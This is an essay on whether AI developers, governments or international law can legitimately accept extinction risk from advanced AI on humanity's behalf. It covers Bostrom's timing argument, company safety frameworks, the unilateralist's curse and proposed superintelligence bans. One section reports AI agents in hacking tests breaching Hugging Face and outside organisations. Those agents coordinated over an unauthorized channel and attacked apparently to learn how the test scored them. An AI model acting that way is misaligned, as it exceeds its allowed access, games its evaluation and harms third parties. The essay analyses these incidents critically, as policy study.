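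Other models produce very different results. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the tolerable risk rises with the economic growth AI would bring, but under some assumptions it is almost zero. Bostrom suggests developing AI quickly and pausing briefly just before full deployment, when researchers can study the finished system. By contrast, in the main model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a month's pause is worth most at the start of a rapid takeoff and does more harm than good after about sixteen months, though later pauses can be worth more than earlier ones if stronger models make safety research more productive.

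Bostrom does not claim to have settled what anyone should do. The calculation in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* counts only people now alive. His 2003 work found that if future generations also count, very long delays could in theory be best, provided they reduced existential risk. When a reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong objected that the paper assumed away almost all the moral problems, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people was the correct stance.

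The surgery analogy also leaves out the patient's consent, which a surgeon needs even when the disease would otherwise be fatal. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He rejects as paternalistic the idea of overriding them because they supposedly misunderstand their own interests, and would ask for a solid majority of the world's population to agree.

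Humanity also differs from a single patient because its members have conflicting interests. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, and averaging their life expectancies hides this conflict. In a footnote, he allows the risk to mean the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for centuries. Few people would think those two cases are equally fair.

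Letting a risk continue is not equivalent to creating one. Suppose a water company could add a compound to a town's reservoir that would cure most of the town's cancers but had a 5 percent chance of poisoning everyone. If the company leaves the water alone, some residents will die of cancer, but the company will not have caused it. If it adds the compound without asking, the residents have a complaint even if nobody is poisoned, because the company was the source of that danger.

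The difference matters less when someone has a duty to help. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown cannot excuse herself by saying that she didn't push him in. Governments have a duty to protect their citizens' health, so they cannot ignore 170,000 deaths a day. But a ban on advanced AI is also an action, since it would stop researchers from developing treatments that patients might want. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes such a ban, concedes that it would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities. Imposing a ban therefore requires authority, just as developing advanced AI does. Bostrom's argument makes the decision harder, but it doesn't remove the need for a legitimate decision-maker.

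Unlike extinction, a decision to wait can be reversed. Bostrom answers that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, partly because the people in charge at any given time will tend to be neither very old nor very sick, and so will always have reason to wait a little longer. That is a fair worry and a reason to give any pause an end date. Less advanced AI may also provide some of the cures without the risk of building superintelligence. Bostrom grants that if it produced effective treatments for ageing, it could make sense to delay superintelligence for much longer, perhaps 50 years.

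Human rights law offers another test. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that legitimate goals such as medical research could never justify humanity losing control of AI and going extinct. That is surely right, but it leaves open how small the chance of that outcome would have to be for the pursuit of cures to justify the risk.

### One in a billion, or one in twenty

If the risk were one in a billion, the expected toll would be eight deaths, about as many as occur worldwide every four seconds. Physicists once debated risks of about this size from particle colliders. The negligible-risk argument would then be strong, provided that someone other than the developer had made the estimate. AI would need the same kind of approval as aircraft and medicines, and Masley would be right that a majority's dislike of it was no reason for a ban. The argument from use would still be wrong, because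 buying a chatbot does not show that the buyer accepts a risk of extinction, but nobody would need that argument. It would be hard to justify delaying a cure for cancer because of such a small risk.

At a 5 percent risk of killing everyone, the expected toll is 400 million deaths, and the negligible-risk argument is plainly false. The record of earlier technologies doesn't support building without permission, because none of them carried a known risk of this size to everyone alive. Daily use of chatbots doesn't support it either, and Masley himself says his defence of minorities doesn't extend to cases like this. Only the harm of waiting still counts for much, because about 400 million people die every six and a half years at ordinary death rates. Someone with a dying child might accept a 5 percent risk for a good chance of a cure, and her neighbour might refuse it for the sake of his own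 healthy children. Bostrom's argument gives her a reason to accept, but it doesn't give a developer the right to decide for either of them.

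## Can a private company accept the risk for everyone else?

For now, developers decide for themselves whether to accept the risk, under safety policies they wrote. These policies, often called frontier safety frameworks, list dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards the company plans to add when it does. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI.

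### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, including threats to humanity's existence. Every three to six months, the company's own experts assess its models and draft a Risk Report, which other employees criticise. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release may go ahead. The report must explain why Anthropic believes that the benefits justify the risks. After approving it, the two send it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

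Anthropic's Trust, an oversight body whose members include former US Federal Reserve head Ben Bernanke, can appoint a majority of the company's board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. But the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the company's share prospectus.

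The two executives need the board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report only when the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk and Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because its own models add little to it. The policy therefore includes a procedure for continuing when Anthropic believes the total risk is high.

Anthropic also sets its own thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The threshold for automated research is the most important one for extinction risk, because AI that speeds up its own development could cause every other danger to arrive faster than people can respond. Anthropic counts this threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling of the normal rate of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. It revised the definition in April 2026 and again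 in July.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a document published the day before had said that Anthropic's newest model did not meet it. The two statements can both be true, because the earlier one was only about that model.

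Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop, but it must pursue ambitious security projects, log its critical development work and test its models' behaviour more thoroughly. It must also get an outside review if a report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits important information. The reviewer comments on the report, but Anthropic does not need the reviewer's approval.

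Until February 2026, Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund note that a footnote to the policy contained an escape clause. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, and the second widened this to cases where a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model while the company is clearly in the lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. It may also pause whenever it chooses, as it did in November when it delayed training its next model.

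### How OpenAI decided about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds for models. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, when only the company's own staff and systems are using it.

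Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees the decision. Altman was a member when OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024. He was no longer on it when OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* described it as independent and named Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, as its chair. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release.

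GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra's hacking abilities were Critical, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its tightened controls, Reuters reported. *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation on 1 September, and two days later OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. So a company can place a model in its highest danger category and start selling it the same week if its leadership judges the safeguards sufficient.

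Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's framework includes an estimate of extinction risk, and a Critical rating for hacking isn't one. Anthropic looks for a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, and OpenAI wants safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, but not one in a hundred, can't tell from either document whether the companies are staying within her limit.

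No outside body has to approve these decisions. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them choose the thresholds. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker document to satisfy such laws, and that this document sets no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts his dispute with Amodei.

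### Legal freedom and expertise

No law forbids developers from building advanced AI, but that doesn't make them anyone's representatives. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests with the long-term benefit of humanity, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains. However, under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting that balance.

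In its prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, called this "a governance issue" rather than an ordinary technology risk. An investor alarmed by the warning could decline to buy the shares, but she would still be exposed to the risk, as would a customer who cancels a subscription.

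The companies also claim expertise. Anthropic suggests in the prospectus that it is the company best placed to deal with AI risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Its engineers know its models best, but engineering knowledge can't settle how much danger people should face in return for new medicines.

The experts also have a stake in the answer. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic believes it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research, the activity that its most important threshold is supposed to control.

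### "Someone less careful would build it"

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December, and the email became public years later in the lawsuit between them. In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, hoping to build AI more carefully. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now race one another.

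Anthropic makes the same argument in its current policy. It says that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He argues that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how, so he rejects the comparison to a roll of the dice with fixed odds.

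He is right that the odds aren't fixed, but that doesn't show that adding a careful developer improves them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reckless developer's system would carry a 20 percent risk of extinction and a careful developer's 5 percent. If the careful developer replaces the reckless one, the risk falls to 5 percent. If both go ahead and the risks are independent, it rises to 1 − (0.95 × 0.80), or 24 percent. On these figures, the careful developer's entry lowers the risk only if it has more than about a 21 percent chance of keeping the reckless one out.

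Amodei answers that a careful company can make its rivals safer without driving them out of business, because they copy its practices to compete for staff and customers. He calls this the Race to the Top. He says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. If this halved the reckless developer's risk to 10 percent, the total risk with both building would be 14.5 percent, which is lower than the original 20 percent from the reckless developer alone.

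Other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, which is some evidence that a leading company can set a good example, although Williams and Freund worry that they may now copy its retreat from the pause pledge. The evidence on speed is less favourable. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had been growing about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. If a lead shortens the time everybody has to make AI safe, that harm may outweigh the benefit of the good example.

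Even if weighing the risks and benefits favours Anthropic, that justifies only some of what the company does. Suppose a bus driver collapses at the wheel and a passenger takes over. Nobody asked her to, but she is probably right to do it, since the alternative is worse. That gives her a reason to keep the bus on the road until she can stop it safely, but it doesn't entitle her to drive the other passengers to a city of her choice. If a qualified driver gets on, she should give up the seat.

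A developer may justify taking the risk by pointing to the danger from its rivals. This argument can excuse building what is needed to prevent something worse, until someone with the authority to restrain the rivals does so. But it can't give the developer the authority to accept the risk for everyone, because several developers can make the same argument about one another. Anthropic and OpenAI may each think they are more careful than the other, but that can't give both of them the right to decide for humanity.

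A company that uses this excuse also has a duty to help create a body that could restrain everyone. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should push harder for regulation. Anthropic accepts in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Amodei has since proposed federal legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. Calvin objects that an earlier draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden much state law and made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system.

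### The unilateralist's curse

Companies that decide separately can produce a bad result even if none of them is reckless or greedy. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper of that name. It arises when several people could each take an action that would affect everybody, and each relies on their own judgement. The action then happens if even one of them thinks it is a good idea, so the most optimistic person effectively decides.

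Suppose that a project is in fact too dangerous to build. Five developers study it independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The project stays unbuilt only if all five get it right, so the chance that at least one proceeds is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

If five companies each consider a project that should not be built, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to build it, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will. The public would face that risk even though each company could truthfully say that it is right nine times out of ten about such projects. With ten companies, the chance would be 65 percent.

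Real developers are not independent. They hire from the same small pool of researchers and use similar tests, so they will often make the same mistakes. This brings the figure down towards 10 percent, but none of them will catch a mistake that they all share. Competition raises the figure, because once one company goes ahead, the others have a reason to relax their standards. OpenAI has said that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

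Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this situation share their evidence and give weight to one another's judgement, or defer to a group decision. Assuming independent errors, the five developers could reduce the chance of building the project by mistake from 41 percent to about 0.9 percent, without becoming wiser or more honest, by agreeing to proceed only when at least three of them thought it safe.

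The curse also works in reverse. If each of the five companies could veto a safe project, and each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the group would block it 41 percent of the time. This is a reason not to give everyone on Earth a veto, which individual consent would require. A majority rule reduces both kinds of mistake, but it leaves open who gets to vote. If only the five companies voted, they would judge the danger better than one company acting alone, and everyone else would still have no say.

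### Tests that harmed outsiders

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scoring them.

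At the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. A malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency.

The security industry has a settled rule that a firm must get a client's written permission before trying to break into its computers to find weaknesses. A tester who attacks a system without permission may be committing a crime. Hugging Face had given OpenAI no such permission. The developers had wrongly judged that their tests would stay inside a closed environment, and other organisations suffered the consequences.

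The damage was small compared with what the companies themselves warn about, and people survived to investigate it, which would be impossible after an extinction. Hugging Face noticed and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers. The incidents don't prove that AI will kill everyone, but they show that a developer can impose a risk on strangers before it releases anything, by running a test it wrongly believes is contained.

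A company that judges its own remaining risk also writes the first account of what went wrong, and Anthropic's was incomplete. According to Calvin, the company told Congress that the breaches were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked that statement back.

### Dissent inside the companies

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. He had joined earlier that year because of the company's reputation for safety. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, so resigning probably cost him a good deal of money. According to the website The State of AI, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving.

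Coxon's account of competitive pressure largely agrees with Anthropic's, but he drew the opposite conclusion. One resignation is weak evidence of what employees generally believe, since those who disagree with him mostly stay and say nothing. Evan Hubinger was leading alignment work at Anthropic when he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

Employees have more influence than the public. Anthropic shows unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 of them, lets staff report violations anonymously, and promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns. They can also refuse to work. But Coxon could withdraw only his labour, because he was still exposed to the risk after leaving the company.

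### Attempts to share the decision

Some people inside the companies have tried to give outsiders a part in these decisions. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, describes one attempt in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023). After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he and his colleagues spent years trying to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", with independent trustees as well as an ordinary board. The plan never took effect, and Google kept control.

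Google tried something much weaker in March 2019, when it announced an external council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, as Kelsey Piper reported in Vox. The council could not have vetoed anything, so its failure made little difference to what Google built, but it shows how hard it is for a company to choose who speaks for the public. Conservatives are part of the public too, but Google had no fair selection procedure it could cite when its staff objected to James.

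In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed instead that developers give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Later that month, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that also included outside evaluation. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down by itself.

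In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

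This is better than a company reviewing itself. METR's finding that Anthropic had probably doubled its pace came from an earlier review with less formal access, and it gave outsiders information they could not have got any other way. But Anthropic redacted much of that review. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help others go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR. Developers also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator who wants more work has a reason to be agreeable.

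UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. A bank examiner, though, works for a public authority that can fine the bank, remove its executives or close it, and the bank can't make the examiner leave. METR can publish a warning, but Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still decide whether to go ahead. Amodei now wants a law to require embedded evaluators, and that law could give them or a regulator the legal power to stop a developer.

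## Can one national government accept the risk for other countries?

Governments often accept deadly risks for their citizens, and occasionally they say how large a risk they will accept. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of sudden accidental death that people near a power station already faced. The commission calculated that this allowed an added risk of about one in two million a year. It could decide this without the agreement of people living near reactors because Congress had given it the authority, and voters could elect a Congress that would take that authority away.

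An elected government has the best existing claim to decide whether to accept a risk from AI. It can order a company to hand over test results, hire its own experts to read them, and prosecute executives who lie. People who lose the argument can try again at the next election. If Congress voted to permit a stated level of extinction risk, Americans who disagreed would have a much weaker complaint than they have now.

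A national government has a weaker claim to accept a risk for people in other countries than for its own citizens. The French nuclear power station at Cattenom is near Luxembourg. French voters elect the governments that keep it open, while Luxembourgers, who would share the fallout from an accident, can only ask France to close it, as their government repeatedly has. A reactor endangers people without a vote in a few neighbouring regions, but a risk of extinction extends to people in every country, most of whom have no vote in the country accepting it. About 77 million people voted for Donald Trump in 2024, just under 1 percent of the people now alive. A president also represents the citizens who voted against him or stayed at home, but not the 96 percent of humanity outside the United States.

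Governments sometimes harm foreigners without asking them. When the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, companies in Brazil may go bankrupt, yet hardly anyone thinks Brazilians should vote on American rates. But Brazil can respond by changing its own policy or negotiating, and next year's decision may help it. If advanced AI caused human extinction, no one would be left to respond or to benefit from a later decision.

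A government's duty to its own citizens justifies favoring them in many ways, such as giving them the first doses of a new medicine, but it doesn't justify putting other people in danger. Similarly, a mother may spend her money only on her own children, but she may not drive through a neighbor's garden to get them to school on time.

### The duty not to harm other countries

International law first dealt with this problem in a dispute over a smelter. In the 1920s and 1930s, a private company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide down the Columbia valley into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no country may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It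 held Canada responsible for the company's conduct and set limits on how the smelter could operate.

Lawyers call this the no-harm rule, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, now treats a broader version of it as binding on every country. The Court applied the rule to climate change in a July 2025 advisory opinion, which the UN General Assembly had requested after a campaign led by Vanuatu. It held unanimously that countries must use all the means at their disposal to prevent activities under their control from causing significant harm to the climate. This is a duty of due diligence, so a government must make the effort expected of a responsible government with its knowledge and resources, but need not guarantee success. The Court also said that a government can break this duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions. An advisory opinion is not binding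 in itself, but it sets out what the Court thinks existing law already requires.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out what due diligence involves in its 2001 draft articles on hazardous activities. Under the articles, a company needs its government's authorisation before it starts a hazardous activity, and the government must first assess the danger to other countries. If the assessment finds a risk of significant harm abroad, the government must notify the countries likely to suffer it, share what it knows, and wait up to six months for their reply before deciding. The governments must then consult. If they can't agree, the first government may still authorise the activity without the other countries' consent, but it must take their interests into account. These rules limit how a country may expose others to danger, but they don't give it the right to accept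 the danger on their behalf.

The International Law Commission's definition of risk includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which seems to fit extinction from AI. The United States could not easily claim it was unaware of the danger, because the test is what a properly informed observer ought to have known, and Anthropic's own prospectus warns of existential risks. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary would still need to have assessed it.

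The rule doesn't fit AI risk perfectly. The draft articles are not a treaty, and they cover harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. The Commission had fumes, dams and reactors in mind. Deaths caused by an AI system would be physical enough, but it is less clear that software copying itself onto foreign servers would be. The Court's opinion is about the environment. Some governments also resist extending the rule to computing. Britain said in 2021 that countries' practice had not yet established a specific due diligence rule for cyberspace. No court has extended the rule to a private developer's extinction risk, though one probably could.

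A country can break its duty to assess a danger to other countries even if nobody has been hurt yet. In 2015 the ICJ found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along the San Juan river without first assessing the risk to Nicaragua, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road did it significant harm. In principle, a country could bring the same complaint about an unreleased AI system, but the Court can only hear cases between countries that have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none in force.

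### What the courts said about nuclear fallout

Between 1946 and 1958 the United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory that it administered for the United Nations. The islanders had no vote in American elections. In March 1954 the Castle Bravo test released about 15 megatons, two and a half times what its designers had predicted, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Fallout sickened the people of Rongelap atoll and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crewman died that September. The Marshallese petitioned the UN that spring to stop the tests, but they continued for four more years.

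A settlement that took effect in 1986 put $150 million into a fund for the Marshall Islands and barred further claims over US nuclear tests there. The tribunal it created awarded more than $2 billion, most of which the fund could not pay. The ICJ never ruled on whether the tests were lawful. The Marshall Islands sued the nuclear powers at the Court in 2014, but for failing to negotiate disarmament. In 2016 the Court declined to decide the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the Court's president cast the deciding vote.

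Australia and New Zealand got further when they asked the ICJ in May 1973 to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over Polynesia. Besides raising health concerns, Australia argued that fallout landing on its territory without its consent violated its right to decide whether Australians would be exposed to artificial radiation. France made the negligible-risk argument, that the amounts were too small to matter, and refused to appear in court.

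In June 1973 the International Court of Justice voted eight to six for an interim order telling France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia and New Zealand. France kept testing that summer and the next. In 1974 its new president and several ministers announced that the atmospheric tests were ending, and in December the Court held, by nine votes to six, that these public statements legally bound France. Since Australia and New Zealand had got what they wanted, the Court said, there was nothing left to decide. It therefore never ruled on whether one country may expose another to a small danger without permission, although several dissenting judges thought Australia had asked for exactly that ruling.

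Australia's own record complicates its argument, because it shows that a national government can accept a risk for its citizens and still fail some of them badly. In the 1950s Australia let Britain explode twelve nuclear bombs on Australian soil, and the Aboriginal people who lived near the test sites had very little say.

The French case is encouraging in that a lawsuit and protests helped stop the tests without a final ruling. But other countries could check that France was keeping its word, because an atmospheric nuclear explosion is easy to detect from another continent. A promise not to train an AI system would be much harder to check, because a company can train one inside an ordinary-looking building.

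### What Washington has decided

Trump has come closer than any other leader to accepting the risk publicly. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* doubts that he knew what the word means to AI researchers, since he was announcing that American documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" sounds fake. If that's right, he was promoting the whole industry, not making a considered decision about extinction. His audience included representatives of the people who would bear the risk, but he told them his policy without asking for their agreement.

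A week later he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign. The one-page document calls for each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

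The accord leaves the decision with the developers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing. Its four layers of control set no limit on acceptable risk and give no evaluator the power to stop a release. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Even if the accord is read generously as authorising developers to accept the risk on behalf of Americans, a promise between a president and six executives does not authorise them to accept it for people in other countries.

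Some members of Congress want the opposite. Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would stop companies from training or modifying any system built with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before release. Superintelligence would remain permanently illegal, with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

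The ban may be broader than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, mentions only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both wordings would cover superintelligence in the usual sense, but the summary's would also cover a system that was only as good as people at many things, which some developers may already have.

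Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections on 3 November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban the next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. The bill's prospects have improved but are still poor. Both versions lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Trump would almost certainly veto the bill, since The Standard says that his Executive Order 14409 rules out even mandatory licensing of new models.

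A narrower law is more likely. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on what a bill should contain, but the leading ideas included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting. A bipartisan draft from June, Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also includes a part on governing the most advanced AI. Any of these could give American voters some control over developers. People in other countries would be safer too, but they would depend on legislators they did not elect.

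### Britain and the European Union

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British parliament, introduced a bill in September to ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" by overpowering or evading the country's authorities. It would also let the government restrict the inputs needed to build such a system.

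More than 70 members of Parliament's two houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill, but his government replied that it was not the right approach, Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). British bills without government support rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would go little further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November. If it passed, it would bind Google DeepMind's laboratories in London but not Google's in California.

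The European Union already has a binding law, the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in the American bill. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Europeans therefore have legal power over American developers that Kenyans and Peruvians lack.

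The EU's AI Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. A code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply, leaves that judgement mainly to the developer. A company that signs the code must list its model's systemic risks, including loss of human control. It sets measurable risk tiers, explains why it considers a given tier acceptable, and promises to go ahead with the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must report all this to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, but the Act still binds all five.

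Unlike the companies' voluntary frameworks, the EU's AI Act lets a public body overrule a developer. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, demand further safeguards, or order it to withdraw a model from the European market. Withdrawal works well against a product that harms its users but badly against a risk of extinction, because the model could still be running in Texas.

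### If the government owned the developers

Some proposals would bring the decision closer to the public by giving people a share of the AI companies. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a public investment fund through a one-time tax on the largest AI companies' stock, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Tom's Hardware describes the aim as 50 percent public ownership, with a $1,000 dividend for every American. By contrast, in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI before China.

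Public ownership would address some of Americans' complaints. Voters could remove the people in charge, and the profits would no longer go only to shareholders. People in other countries would face the same danger without getting a vote or a share of the profits.

It could change the government's legal position, though. At present the United States only has to show due diligence in supervising private companies. Owning shares in them would not usually change that by itself, but if the government directed a programme to build superintelligence, the programme's acts would be the government's own, as the Pacific nuclear tests were.

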